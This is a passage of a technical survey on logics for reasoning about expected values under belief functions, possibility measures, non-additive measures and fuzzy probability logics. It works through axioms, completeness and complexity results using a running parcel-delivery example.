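The completeness proof is simpler than the one for sets of measures. E7, E8 and E10 turn every term e(γ) into a sum of terms e(φ) with propositional φ. With N basic propositions there are 2^(2ᴺ) inequivalent formulas, so p and q give 16. Halpern and Pucella use one variable for each. They add the inequalities that make every variable non-negative, *true* equal to 1 and *false* equal to 0, along with every instance of E9 for these formulas. A solution then assigns a number to every event in a structure with one world per atom, and the added inequalities are exactly the conditions for those numbers to be a belief function. The proof doesn't need Walley's natural extension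 theorem, because the beliefs in events determine the expected values. If the system has no solution, its negation is an instance of Ineq, as before.

The proof uses E9 only for propositional formulas, since E10 covers the other gambles. By the argument of de Cooman and colleagues, one could instead keep E9 for all gambles and replace E10 with superadditivity (E6).

### Translation into likelihood formulas

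Because beliefs in events determine expected beliefs, every expectation formula has an equivalent likelihood formula. Let d₀ < d₁ < … < dₘ be the possible values of a gamble γ, and let ψⱼ be the propositional formula "γ is at least dⱼ". The translation replaces e(γ) with the Choquet sum

d₀ + (d₁ − d₀)ℓ(ψ₁) + … + (dₘ − dₘ₋₁)ℓ(ψₘ).

For example, 2e(p+q) > 1 becomes 2ℓ(p∨q) + 2ℓ(p∧q) > 1, and e(p+2q) becomes ℓ(p∨q) + ℓ(q) + ℓ(p∧q).

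The number of likelihood terms depends on how many values the gamble can take. The gamble p₁ + 2p₂ + 4p₃ + … with n propositions takes 2ⁿ values, so its translation has 2ⁿ − 1 terms, or 1,023 for ten propositions. Halpern and Pucella wrote in 2007 that they did not know whether a shorter translation exists. The following argument shows that none exists for these gambles when n is at least 2.

1. Take one world per atom and treat the masses as unknowns. The beliefs in different non-empty events are linearly independent functions of the masses, since one can recover every mass from the beliefs and there are as many masses as beliefs.
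2. Suppose a likelihood formula is equivalent to e(γ) ≥ 1. It must change truth value exactly where e(γ) passes 1. A Boolean combination of inequalities can change truth value only on the boundary of one of them. Finitely many other boundaries cannot cover the surface where e(γ) = 1, so one inequality in the formula must have that surface as its boundary.
3. The two sides of that inequality therefore differ by a multiple of e(γ) − 1. Since e(γ) is a sum of 2ⁿ − 1 beliefs in different events, linear independence means that all of them appear in the inequality.

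The argument fails at step 1 under a single probability measure because probabilities of events are linearly dependent. Since ℓ(p∨q) + ℓ(p∧q) = ℓ(p) + ℓ(q), n terms are enough.

The argument rules out short *equivalent* formulas, but deciding satisfiability only requires a likelihood formula that is satisfiable exactly when the original is. A short one always exists, because satisfiability is NP-complete in both languages.

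### Mass functions with few positive entries

The long translation does not make satisfiability harder, because we can work with masses directly. A mass function on 2ᴺ atoms can have about 2^(2ᴺ) positive entries, but Halpern and Pucella show that very few are needed. As before, we only need to consider a conjunction of expectation inequalities and negated ones.

1. Introduce an unknown mass for each set of atoms. By the mass-weighted minimum, e(γ) is a linear function of these unknowns, in which the coefficient of each set is the lowest value of γ on it.
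2. The conjunction becomes a system with one linear constraint per conjunct, plus the requirement that the masses sum to 1. By the same fact about linear systems as for sets of measures, at most n sets need positive mass, where n is the length of the formula.
3. These sets may still contain enormously many worlds. For each set and each gamble in the formula, keep one world where the gamble is lowest on that set, and discard the rest. Every gamble keeps its minimum on every set, so no expected value changes, and at most n² worlds remain.

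In the parcel example, suppose a formula mentions only the gambles p+q and ¬p. On the set of all worlds, p+q is lowest at w3 and ¬p is lowest at w1 and w2. Keeping only w2 and w3 preserves both minimum values, so the mass of 1/2 moves from {w1,w2,w3} to {w2,w3}.

The certificate for a "yes" answer lists the remaining worlds, the sets and their masses. A computer can check it by finding each gamble's minimum on each set, multiplying it by the set's mass and adding up the products, so the problem is in NP.

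### Bounds on a probability, or weights of evidence

The lower expectation and the mass-weighted minimum suggest different readings of a belief function. On the lower-bound reading, there is a probability measure that we only partly know, and the belief in an event is the lowest probability the event could have. On Shafer's evidence reading, the probabilities concern the evidence, such as whether the neighbour counted, and the belief in an event is the probability that the evidence implies it. This reading does not require an unknown true probability of "two parcels arrive".

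Both readings give every gamble the same expected value, so no expectation formula can distinguish them. They differ when new information arrives, and Denœux stresses that the two theories have different rules for conditioning. Suppose the household learns that the number of parcels was not one. On the evidence reading, if the neighbour saw something arrive, two parcels must have arrived. The mass on {w1,w2} therefore moves to {w2}, and the belief in q rises from 1/4 to 1/2. On the lower-bound reading, we condition each compatible measure and take the lowest result. This is (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3, given by the measure with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

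The evidence reading seems right here, because the neighbour's reliability has not changed. But if the numbers were bounds on the frequency of deliveries, the answer 1/2 would be too high, because a frequency of 1/3 would be consistent with everything the household knows. A belief function alone does not determine which rule to use.

### Smets and the pignistic expectation

Shafer's 1976 book did not cover decisions, and his later paper on them, which replaced utilities with goals, remained unpublished for decades. Philippe Smets, who also rejected the lower-bound reading, proposed an influential alternative, the transferable belief model. In this model, people hold beliefs as belief functions but convert them into a probability measure when they have to act, dividing the mass of each set equally among its worlds. Smets called this measure pignistic, from the Latin *pignus*, a bet.

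In the example, w1 gets 1/8 + 1/6 = 7/24, w2 gets 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/6 = 13/24, and w3 gets 1/6. The pignistic expectation of the number of parcels is therefore 7/24 + 26/24 = 11/8, which is between the expected belief of 3/4 and the expected plausibility of 2.

Smets gave two main arguments. The first is that a person who bets according to a probability measure cannot be led into a set of bets that is certain to lose. The second is that the conversion should be linear. If a coin toss will decide which of two bodies of evidence someone receives, the probabilities they use for betting before the toss should be the average of those they would use afterwards. Linearity reduces the problem to dividing the mass of a single set among its worlds, and equal shares are the natural choice if nothing distinguishes those worlds.

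The argument from sure loss has the same weakness as de Finetti's, since someone who buys at the lower expectation and sells at the upper one also avoids sure loss. The stronger objection to expected belief is that it is very cautious. If all the mass is on the set of all worlds, the expected belief in any gamble is its worst value. The household would then pay nothing for a ticket that pays 100 if any parcel arrives.

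The main objection to Smets is that the pignistic expectation depends on how finely we divide the worlds. Suppose the household splits w3 into "none arrives and it rains" and "none arrives and it is dry". The average of p+q over all worlds falls from 1 to 3/4, and the pignistic expectation falls from 11/8 to 5/4, although the household has learned nothing about parcels. Expected belief is still 3/4. Denœux cites a theorem of Wilson's that, over all such refinements, the pignistic expectation ranges between the lower and upper expectations, so it can come as close as we like to 3/4 or to 2. Smets answered that a person must choose a "betting frame" before calculating, but Denœux notes that the basis for choosing is not always clear.

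Smets's *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013) shows how much the result depends on the choice of frame. If someone knows only that a probability measure belongs to some set, Smets applies the conversion on a larger frame than the set of outcomes, which gives the same result as a uniform prior over the measures.

The economist Jean-Yves Jaffray's dominance axiom leads to another objection. It requires that if one set of possible outcomes is at least as good as another in both its worst and its best member, then it is at least as good overall. Suppose we know nothing about which of three worlds is true. One ticket pays 0, 10 and 10 in the three worlds, and another pays 0, 9 and 10, so the first is never worse. But if the betting frame consists of payoffs, the first ticket is worth 5, the average of 0 and 10, and the second is worth 19/3, the average of 0, 9 and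 10. If the frame consists of worlds, the first is worth 20/3 and the second is still worth 19/3, so the order is right.

Jaffray's axiom implies that the value of a set depends only on its worst and best outcomes. Expected belief meets this condition, and so does any fixed weighted average of the lower and upper expectations. In the parcel example, the average with equal weights is (3/4 + 2)/2 = 11/8. This equals the pignistic value, but the average does not change when the household splits w3. The weight represents how pessimistic a person is about ambiguity. *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) criticises Smets's model for having no such parameter, but Denœux suggests that this may be part of the model's practical appeal. *A Class Inference Scheme With Dempster-Shafer Theory for Learning Fuzzy-Classifier Systems* (2025) still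 uses the pignistic conversion to turn belief masses into decisions.

If we interpret e as the pignistic expectation, we get the same logic as for a single probability measure, because every pignistic expectation is the expectation under a probability measure, and every probability measure on finitely many worlds is its own pignistic conversion. AX-prob is therefore sound and complete for this interpretation. The formula e(p) + e(¬p) < 1 is then unsatisfiable, although it is true of the household under expected belief because half of the household's evidence supports neither p nor ¬p.

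## Expectation under possibility measures and other non-additive measures

The neighbour's report put mass on {w2}, on {w1,w2} and on the set of all worlds, and each of these sets contains the one before it. When the sets with positive mass are nested like this, the plausibility of a union of two events is the larger of their two plausibilities. An event that overlaps one set in the chain also overlaps every larger set, so the union overlaps the same sets as whichever event overlaps more of them. A plausibility function of this kind is a possibility measure. Conversely, every possibility measure on finitely many worlds comes from nested masses, a result that Halpern and Pucella credit to Didier Dubois and Henri Prade.

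### Possibility and necessity

Suppose a shop tells the household that one parcel is on its way. The household gives probability 1/2 to the message being exact and 1/4 to the shop having counted orders instead of parcels, so that one or two may arrive. It gives the remaining 1/4 to a mix-up with another customer, which would rule nothing out. The possibility of a world is the total mass of the sets that contain it, so w1 has possibility 1, w2 has 1/2 and w3 has 1/4. These three numbers determine the whole measure, because the possibility of an event is the highest possibility among its worlds.

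For any event, either it or its complement has possibility 1, since the two together cover the whole space. Someone who knows nothing about a coin gives possibility 1 to both heads and tails, and no possibility measure gives 1/2 to both. A possibility of 1 therefore means only that nothing counts against the event. How far the evidence supports the event is measured by its necessity, which is 1 minus the possibility of its complement. Necessity is the belief function determined by the same masses, and the necessity of the intersection of two events is the smaller of their necessities.

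| Event | Possibility | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| at least one arrives (p) | 1 | 3/4 |
| two arrive (q) | 1/2 | 0 |
| exactly one arrives | 1 | 1/2 |
| none arrives | 1/4 | 0 |

The expected value of a gamble under a possibility measure is its Choquet sum, with possibility in place of belief. For the number of parcels, this gives 0 + 1·1 + 1·(1/2) = 3/2. Using necessity instead gives 3/4 + 0 = 3/4. We can also get these values from the masses by multiplying each set's mass by a number of parcels in that set and adding the products. The highest number in each set gives 3/2, and the lowest gives 3/4.

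| Set of worlds | Mass | Highest number | Lowest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| {w1} | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| {w1,w2} | 1/4 | 2 | 1 |
| {w1,w2,w3} | 1/4 | 2 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 3/2 | 3/4 |

So 3/2 is an upper expectation, the highest expected number of parcels under any probability measure that gives no event a probability greater than its possibility. The measure that splits its probability equally between w1 and w2 attains it. In the expectation language, e(γ) stands for the upper expectation, and −e(−γ) for the expectation under necessity. In betting terms, e(γ) is a selling price. A household that bought at these prices would pay 1 for a bet on p and 1/4 for a bet on ¬p, and get back exactly 1 from the two bets together.

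### The max property and the axioms

Like expected belief, expected possibility is monotone, positively affinely homogeneous and comonotonically additive. It also has the **max property**: the expected value of the indicator of U∪V is the larger of the expected values of the indicators of U and V. Halpern and Pucella prove that if a function from gambles to numbers has these four properties, it is the expectation for exactly one possibility measure. The proof is the same as for belief functions, except that it uses the max property instead of inclusion-exclusion to show that the values of indicators form the right kind of measure. Subadditivity follows from the four properties.

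The max property holds for events but not for gambles. At each of the three worlds, the gamble p+q equals the larger of p∧¬q and 2q. Under the shop's message, those two gambles each have expected value 1, but p+q has expected value 3/2.

The axiom system for possibility measures, AX-poss, keeps monotonicity (E5), positive affine homogeneity (E7 and E8) and comonotonic additivity (E10). In place of E9 it has an axiom for the max property:

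- **E11.** (e(φ₁) ≥ e(φ₂)) ⇒ (e(φ₁∨φ₂) = e(φ₁))

E10 needs a small repair, both here and for belief functions. Halpern and Pucella require the propositions in the two gambles to be mutually exclusive, but the propositions must also together cover every world. Otherwise the axiom applies to the gambles p and −p, with p as the only proposition, and implies e(p) + e(−p) = 0, which would make the possibility of p equal to its necessity. The repair doesn't affect the completeness proofs, which apply E10 only to lists of propositions that cover every world.

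Let p mean that at least one parcel arrives and q that two do. Two parcels cannot arrive unless at least one does, so e(q∧¬p) = 0. From this premise, we can use AX-poss to prove that e(p+q) = e(p) + e(q).

1. As under belief functions, p+q has the same value at every world as (p∨q) + (p∧q), and E10 gives e(p+q) = e(p∨q) + e(p∧q).
2. The formula p∨q is equivalent to p∨(q∧¬p). Since e(p) is at least 0, which is the value of e(q∧¬p), E11 gives e(p∨q) = e(p).
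3. The formula q is equivalent to (p∧q)∨(q∧¬p), so in the same way e(q) = e(p∧q).

For possibility measures, the premise e(¬q∨p) = 1 is too weak and e(q∧¬p) = 0 is the one that works, the reverse of the case for sets of measures. Suppose the courier's records are unreliable, and the only two worlds with nonzero possibility are w1 and a world where the records show q without p, both fully possible. Then e(¬q∨p) = 1 because of w1, but e(q∧¬p) is also 1, so the premise does not rule out q without p. The conclusion fails, because e(p) + e(q) = 2 and e(p+q) = 1.

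The premises swap roles because e is a lower value in one case and an upper value in the other, and only a lower value of 1 or an upper value of 0 excludes anything. So anyone translating a background fact into the language has to know which measure of uncertainty will be used to interpret it.

### Completeness, translation and complexity

The completeness proof follows the one for belief functions, with instances of E11 in place of those of E9. The new instances are if-then statements instead of plain inequalities, but the proof still works because the axiom Ineq covers all Boolean combinations of linear inequalities. A solution of the resulting system assigns a number to each event, and the union of two events gets the larger of their numbers, so the solution describes a possibility measure with one world per atom.

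The Choquet sum translates every expectation formula into a likelihood formula, as it does for belief functions, so the two languages are equally expressive. The translation can again be exponentially long, and again no shorter one exists for the gamble p₁ + 2p₂ + 4p₃ + … with n propositions, when n is at least 2:

1. The 2ⁿ atoms give this gamble the values 0, 1, 2 and so on. Take structures with one world per atom, where the possibilities fall strictly from 1 as the value rises.
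2. In these structures the possibility of an event is that of its lowest-valued world. Each likelihood term is therefore the possibility of a single world, while e(γ) is the sum of the possibilities of all the worlds except the one with value 0.
3. By the same boundary argument as for belief functions, a likelihood formula equivalent to e(γ) ≥ 1 must contain an inequality that mentions all 2ⁿ − 1 possibilities in the sum, with at most one in each term.

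Although the translation is long, satisfiability is no harder than NP-complete, as with belief functions. The earlier method of discarding sets and worlds still works, because a chain of sets remains a chain when we remove some of the sets or restrict them all to the same few worlds. However, we now keep the worlds where each gamble is highest instead of lowest. The certificate is simpler than for belief functions because it needs only one number for each world.

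### Schmeidler's theorem

If we drop the max property, the measure need only be monotone. A monotone measure assigns 0 to the empty event and 1 to the whole space, and never assigns a higher value to an event than to one that contains it. Economists also call a monotone measure a non-additive probability.

The Choquet sum makes sense for any such measure. David Schmeidler's *Integral representation without additivity* (1986) starts with a continuous function from bounded gambles to numbers and assigns each event the function's value on its indicator. The function is the Choquet expectation for those values if and only if it is comonotonically additive. On a finite space, this means that every monotone and comonotonically additive function that gives the constant gamble 1 the value 1 is the expectation for exactly one monotone measure. Homogeneity for positive multiples follows from these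 properties. Any gamble X is comonotonic with itself, so E(2X) = 2E(X). The same reasoning applies to every positive fraction, and monotonicity extends the result to the positive real numbers in between.

Probability measures, belief functions and possibility measures are special cases that each add only a condition on events to the general case. Some lower expectations, such as those of the set P1, are not special cases. The completeness argument above also works without E11 if we use E5 to make the variables monotone, so AX-poss without E11 is sound and complete for arbitrary monotone measures.

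The theorem is the mathematical core of Schmeidler's model of choice under ambiguity, meaning choice based on information that is "too imprecise to be summarized by a probability measure" (Epstein 1999). With the bag of 30 red marbles and 70 that are blue or yellow, a person may prefer a bet of 10 on red to a bet of 10 on blue, because there may be no blue marbles. The same person may prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow", because 70 marbles are certain to win. No single probability measure fits both preferences. The first requires red to be more likely than blue, which would make "red or yellow" more likely than "blue or yellow" and so contradict the second. Daniel Ellsberg made this pattern of choices famous in 1961. A monotone measure that gives each event its lower probability accounts for both preferences, with values of 3 and 0 for the first pair of bets and 7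 and 3 for the second.

Schmeidler (1989) weakened the independence axiom of the standard theory, which requires that a person who prefers one bet to another still does when a coin toss may replace either bet with the same third bet. Suppose that in the example, heads replaces the original bet with a bet on yellow. Someone who started with the bet on blue now wins with probability one half if the marble is blue or yellow, so the unknown proportion no longer matters. The Choquet values become 3.5 for this mixture and 1.5 for the one that started with red, and the preference reverses. Comonotonic independence requires a preference to survive such mixing only when every two of the three bets are comonotonic, so that none of them can hedge another. The bets on blue and yellow are not comonotonic, so the reversal doesn't violate this weaker axiom. From comonotonic independence, together with continuity,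 monotonicity and a complete ranking, Schmeidler derives a utility function and a unique monotone measure. The utilities turn each option into a gamble, comonotonic independence makes the value of these gambles comonotonically additive, and the 1986 theorem then supplies the measure.

Schmeidler calls a person uncertainty averse if they like such mixtures. They are averse exactly when their measure satisfies the inclusion-exclusion inequality for two events, in which case the Choquet value is a lower expectation. A possibility measure satisfies the reversed inequality, so a person who ranks bets by expected possibility seeks ambiguity, while one who uses necessity avoids it. Epstein points out that Schmeidler's definition applies only when the prizes are themselves lotteries with known odds.

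### Possibility degrees as an ordering

The expected value of 3/2 parcels depends on how far apart the possibilities are, but some people who work with possibility hold that only their order is meaningful. A household might know only that one parcel would be no surprise, two would be a mild surprise and none a greater one. The possibilities 1, 1/2 and 1/4 then serve only to rank these outcomes, and 1, 1/4 and 1/16 would rank them equally well. But the choice of numbers affects decisions. With the first set, a bet that pays 2 if two parcels arrive has expected value 1, so the household prefers it to a certain 3/4. With the second set, the bet has expected value 1/2, so the household prefers the certain 3/4.

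The Sugeno integral, which the engineer Michio Sugeno introduced in 1974, is an alternative that avoids adding. It applies to gambles whose payoffs are on the same scale from 0 to 1 as the possibilities. At each world we take the smaller of the payoff and the possibility, and the integral is the largest of these numbers. (For a general monotone measure, we take the smaller of each payoff level and the measure of the event that the gamble pays at least that much, and again choose the largest.) We divide the number of parcels by 2 to put it on the scale from 0 to 1.

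| World | Payoff (p+q)/2 | Possibility | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| w2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| w3 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

The gamble's Sugeno integral is 1/2, and its Choquet sum is 3/4. If we rescale payoffs and possibilities together by any increasing function, the integral is rescaled by the same function, so the ranking of gambles stays the same. The max property now holds for all gambles, meaning that the integral of the pointwise maximum of two gambles is the larger of their integrals.

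Using only comparisons has drawbacks. The gamble p/2 pays 1/2 if anything arrives, and its Sugeno integral is 1/2. The gamble (p+q)/2 never pays less, and it pays an extra 1/2 if two parcels arrive, which has possibility 1/2. But its integral is also 1/2, so the household would pay nothing to swap p/2 for it. The integral also fails axiom E7. The bet q has integral 1/2, so by E7 the gamble 1/2 + q/2 should be worth 3/4, but its integral is 1/2. The expectation language depends on weighted sums, so it is a poor fit for the Sugeno integral. The integral still relies on an assumption about scale, because taking the smaller of a payoff and a possibility requires the two to be comparable. Rescaling the possibilities alone can change the ranking of gambles.

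The dispute is largely about where the degrees come from. In the shop's case, each degree is a sum of probabilities of possible meanings of the message, and the differences between degrees are masses. Adding degrees is then as meaningful as adding probabilities, and 3/2 is a tight upper bound on the expected number of parcels. If the degrees only record which worlds the household finds more surprising, nothing justifies treating 1/2 as half of 1, and the objection to the Choquet sum succeeds.

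### Generalised expected utility

Chu and Halpern offer a framework that covers both cases. In *Great Expectations. Part I*, they allow beliefs and tastes to be qualitative, with degrees such as "unlikely" or "very likely", so that addition and multiplication may not make sense. An *expectation domain* has a set of degrees of plausibility, a set of utilities and a set of values, each with its own ordering relation. It also has an operation ⊗ that combines a degree with a utility, and an operation ⊕ that combines two values. The order in which one combines values with ⊕ must not matter, and combining the highest degree with a utility must leave the utility unchanged. The generalised expected utility of a gamble X is then

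⊕ₓ Pl(X = x) ⊗ x

where x ranges over the values of X and Pl(X = x) is the plausibility that X takes the value x.

If Pl is a probability measure, ⊕ is addition and ⊗ is multiplication, this is the ordinary expected value. If Pl is a possibility measure, ⊕ is maximum and ⊗ is minimum, it is the Sugeno integral, which is 1/2 in the example. But using possibilities with ordinary addition and multiplication does not give the Choquet sum. For the number of parcels, it gives 1·1 + 2·(1/2) = 2, which is higher than the expected number under any compatible probability measure.

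Chu and Halpern's *Great Expectations. Part II* shows that ranking gambles by the Choquet sum has no exact representation of this kind for monotone measures in general. Suppose half the household's evidence shows that something arrives and the other half is uninformative. The gamble p+q pays 1 for one parcel and 2 for two, and another gamble pays 1 for none, 0 for one and 2 for two. For both gambles, the belief that the payoff is exactly 0, exactly 1 or exactly 2 is zero in each case. The formula therefore gives both gambles the same value, whatever its two operations are. The Choquet sum can distinguish them because it uses the belief that the payoff is *at least* 1, which is 1/2 for the first gamble and 0 for the second. This obstacle does not arise for possibility measures, where the possibility of "at least 1" is the larger of the possibilities of exactly 1 and exactly 2. Chu and Halpern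 also show that almost every decision rule, including the Choquet rule, has a representation if one may replace the degrees and utilities by others in the same order.

In Chu and Halpern's framework, every preference relation, even an incomplete or cyclic one, maximises some generalised expected utility. The proof makes each event its own plausibility and each outcome its own utility, with ⊗ pairing them and ⊕ taking unions. The expected utility of an option is then the option itself, and the proof orders these values as the person orders the options. The framework therefore offers no guidance until someone adds constraints. Chu and Halpern regard this as an advantage because it shows exactly what each constraint adds, and they match each of Savage's postulates for rational preference with a condition on the expectation domain.

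*An Algebraic Graphical Model for Decision with Uncertainties, Feasibilities, and Utilities* (2011) points out that the framework also handles only one-step decisions. Decisions with several steps require a way to combine degrees of plausibility with each other. If a first lottery leads with degree p₁ to a second, which gives a utility with degree p₂, the result should be the same as getting that utility directly with the combined degree. The larger-and-smaller pair meets this condition if the combined degree is the smaller of p₁ and p₂. Possibilistic temporal logic uses the same operations for systems that change over time. It replaces "on some path" and "on every path" with bounds on possibility, where a path is as possible as its least possible step. Li (2025), in *Possibilistic Computation Tree Logic over Finitely-Valued Kripke Structures*, gives complete axioms for systems whose steps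 have finitely many degrees of possibility, and proves that satisfiability is complete for exponential time, a class that contains NP.

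## Many-valued logics in which an expected value is a degree of truth

In the expectation logic, the sentence "the expected number of parcels is at least one half" is either true or false. Another family of logics gives sentences about uncertainty a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and uses the logical connectives to do arithmetic on these degrees. It began with *Fuzzy logic and probability* (Hájek, Godo and Esteva 1995), which treats "a parcel will probably arrive" as a vague statement, like "it is cold outside". If an arrival has probability 3/4, the statement is true to degree 3/4.

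Fuzzy logics are logics of vague statements. In most of them, the degree of truth of a compound statement depends only on the degrees of its parts, but the probability of a compound statement also depends on how its parts are related. Flaminio, Inoue and Kozhemiachenko (2026), in *Probabilistic Abduction in a Fuzzy Logic Framework*, give the example of sunny days and warm days, each with probability 1/2. The probability that a day is both is 1/4 if the two are independent, and 1/2 if they always occur together. The probability of A therefore cannot be the degree of truth of A in such a logic.

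Hájek and colleagues make the probability of A the degree of truth of a different statement, Pr(A), which they read as "A is probable". The language then has two layers. Statements inside Pr are true or false and obey classical logic, while statements built from Pr-terms obey a many-valued logic. This separates two sentences that are easy to confuse. In the parcel example, "it is probable that exactly one parcel arrives, and it is probable that exactly two arrive" is true to some degree, but "it is probable that exactly one and exactly two arrive" has degree 0.

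### Arithmetic with truth degrees

The outer layer uses Łukasiewicz logic. If A has degree x and B has degree y, the main connectives work as follows.

| Formula | Truth degree |
|---|---|
| ¬A | 1 − x |
| A → B | 1 − x + y, or 1 if that is more than 1 |
| A ⊕ B | x + y, or 1 if that is more than 1 |
| A ⊙ B | x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative |
| A ↔ B | 1 minus the distance between x and y |

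An implication A → B is fully true when B is at least as true as A. Otherwise, its degree of truth is 1 minus the difference between the degrees of A and B. The connective ⊕ is a kind of "or" that adds degrees of truth.

Suppose again that w1, w2 and w3 have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Then Pr(p) has degree 3/4, Pr(q) has degree 1/4, and Pr(p) ⊕ Pr(q) has degree 1, the expected number of parcels. But that number can be as high as 2, and a truth degree cannot exceed 1, so the formula gives the right answer only up to 1. The remedy is to halve everything. If the language has a constant for 1/2 and a connective • that multiplies degrees, half the expected number of parcels is

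(½ • Pr(p)) ⊕ (½ • Pr(q))

and its degree is 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2.

Halving is also possible without multiplication. We add a new proposition r and require two formulas to be fully true. The first, Pr(r) → ¬Pr(r), means that r has probability at most 1/2. The second, (Pr(r) ⊕ Pr(r)) ↔ Pr(p), then makes the probability of r exactly half that of p. With a similar proposition s for q, half the expected number is Pr(r) ⊕ Pr(s). Flaminio and colleagues use this method to say that cold days are one and a half times as frequent as warm ones.

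This works for every propositional gamble. For example, the bet 3q − ¬p has a negative weight, but ¬p is 1 − p, so the bet equals 3q + p − 1. Dropping the constant and dividing by the total weight, 4, gives (¾ • Pr(q)) ⊕ (¼ • Pr(p)). This formula has degree 3/8, so the expected value is 4 · 3/8 − 1 = 1/2. After the division the weights always add up to 1, so the sum never exceeds 1 and ⊕ does not truncate it.

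### Axioms and graded proofs

Hájek and colleagues add four kinds of axiom to Łukasiewicz logic. Below, ⇒ is the classical implication inside Pr, and → is the many-valued implication outside it.

- Pr(φ), for every axiom φ of classical propositional logic
- Pr(φ⇒ψ) → (Pr(φ) → Pr(ψ))
- Pr(¬φ) ↔ ¬Pr(φ)
- Pr(φ∨ψ) ↔ ((Pr(φ) → Pr(φ∧ψ)) → Pr(ψ))

The last axiom expresses additivity, because the degree of its right side is the probability of φ plus that of ψ minus that of φ∧ψ. For example, let φ be "exactly one arrives", with probability 1/2, and ψ be "two arrive", with probability 1/4. They never hold together, so Pr(φ) → Pr(φ∧ψ) has degree 1 − 1/2 + 0 = 1/2. The whole right side then has degree 1 − 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, which is the probability that at least one arrives. Hájek and colleagues prove that an assignment of degrees to the Pr-terms makes all the axioms fully true exactly when the degrees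 come from a probability measure.

Each line of a proof in this logic is a formula with a lower bound on its degree of truth. If A is true to degree at least r, and A → B to degree at least s, modus ponens gives B to degree at least r + s − 1. Nilsson's premises are that p has probability 3/4 and "if p then q" has probability 1/2. From the second premise, the second axiom gives Pr(p) → Pr(q) to degree at least 1/2. Modus ponens then gives Pr(q) to degree at least 3/4 + 1/2 − 1 = 1/4. These two steps, which look like ordinary logic, yield Nilsson's lower bound.

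The provability degree of a formula is the supremum of the degrees to which one can prove it from the premises. By the completeness theorem, it equals the infimum of the formula's truth degrees over all probability measures that satisfy the premises. The provability degree of Pr(q) is therefore the lower probability of q over those measures, and that of Pr(p) ⊕ Pr(q) is the lower expected number of parcels, if that number is at most 1.

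This kind of completeness extends to infinitely many premises, which is impossible for the expectation logic. Suppose the premises are that q has probability at most 1/2, at most 1/3, at most 1/4 and so on. No finite proof shows that ¬Pr(q) is fully true, but there are proofs to degree 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so its provability degree is 1. Completeness fails for the expectation logic when we add the premise that q has positive probability, and Hájek and colleagues remark that their logic has no obvious way to state such a strict bound.

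They also adapt the axioms to possibility theory by replacing the last two with ¬Pr(*false*) and the rule that the degree of Pr(φ∧ψ) is the smaller of the degrees of Pr(φ) and Pr(ψ). This turns Pr into an operator for necessity, "φ is certain". They leave belief functions as an open problem because the inclusion-exclusion axioms would be very cumbersome, and suggest that extra modal operators might help.

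### Vague events and average truth

So far the statements inside Pr have been true or false. Suppose now that the household asks whether many parcels will arrive, and that "many parcels arrive" is true to degree 1 if two arrive, 1/2 if one does and 0 if none does. The natural probability for this statement is its expected truth value, which is 1/2·1/2 + 1/4·1 + 1/4·0 = 1/2. This is again half the expected number of parcels, but now written as a single term, Pr(½p ⊕ ½q), with the sum inside the operator. Once the inner layer is many-valued, "probably" is an expectation operator for gambles with values between 0 and 1. Cintula and Noguera (2014) gave a general framework, with a completeness theorem, that allows different logics in either layer and so covers vague events.

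We can also ask which ways of assigning numbers to vague statements count as averages. Panti's *Invariant measures in free MV-algebras* uses states, which are functions m from statements to numbers between 0 and 1. A state gives the always-false statement 0 and the always-true one 1, and it satisfies m(A ⊕ B) = m(A) + m(B) whenever A ⊙ B is always 0. This condition means that the degrees of A and B never add up to more than 1, so the degree of A ⊕ B is exactly their sum.

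Tomáš Kroupa and Giovanni Panti proved that every state is an integral. For each state m, there is exactly one probability measure (a regular Borel one, in the general case) on the possible assignments of truth degrees under which m(A) is the average degree of A for every formula A.

1. Treat each statement as a function that gives its degree under each assignment. Extend m from these functions to their sums and differences, and then to rational multiples of those.
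2. Show that the functions obtained in this way come as close as we like to every continuous function.
3. Since m never gives a non-negative function a negative value, it is continuous, and so it extends to all continuous functions in only one way.
4. Apply the Riesz representation theorem, which says that any such function on the continuous functions is the integral for exactly one measure.

With finitely many worlds, this is the representation theorem for expected values under a single probability measure. The extra work is in handling infinitely many assignments and the restriction of m to values between 0 and 1. *Ordered group-valued probability, positive operators, and integral representations* (2018) identifies the unique extension to continuous functions as the difficult part and notes that states ignore statements whose degree is infinitesimal. *Every State on Interval Effect Algebra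 is Integral* (2010) extends the theorem to algebras also used for quantum measurements.

Panti then singles out one of these averages by considering reversible rewritings of the language, which replace the basic statements with compound ones from which the old ones can be recovered. Panti proves that with two or more basic statements, the uniform average over all assignments is the only one that is unchanged by every such rewriting and gives weight zero to every lower-dimensional polyhedron with rational corners. With two basic statements, the assignments form a square, and these polyhedra are points and line segments in it. Under the uniform average, a basic statement x has average truth 1/2 and x ⊕ x has 3/4. This is a more principled argument for uniform weights than the one for Smets's pignistic measure, where redescribing the worlds can change the answer. But it applies to statements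 about which nothing is known, so it doesn't help the household, which has evidence about the parcels.

### Translations to and from linear inequalities

In *Classical and Fuzzy Two-Layered Modal Logics for Uncertainty*, Baldi, Cintula and Noguera (2020) translate the many-valued logic and the logic of linear inequalities into each other. They prove that both translations are faithful, meaning that a conclusion follows from some premises exactly when the translated conclusion follows from the translated premises. For this they add a connective △ to Łukasiewicz logic, where △A has degree 1 if A is fully true and 0 otherwise. They also translate a version of the inequality logic that allows products of probabilities into a logic with both △ and a product connective.

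Truth degrees in Łukasiewicz logic explain why this is possible. As a function of the degrees of its basic statements, the degree of any formula is continuous and consists of finitely many linear pieces with integer coefficients, and every function of this kind with values between 0 and 1 belongs to some formula. The inequality 2ℓ(p) + 2ℓ(q) ≥ 1, which says that the expected number of parcels is at least one half, becomes

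△(Pr(p) ⊕ Pr(p) ⊕ Pr(q) ⊕ Pr(q)).

The part in brackets is fully true exactly when the sum reaches 1. The statement "more likely than not, something arrives" becomes ¬△(Pr(p) → ¬Pr(p)), so △ also lets us express the missing strict bounds. In the other direction, the statement that a Łukasiewicz formula is fully true splits into linear inequalities, one for each linear piece of the formula's truth function. Under a single probability measure, every expectation formula has a short likelihood equivalent, so the translations cover the expectation language too.

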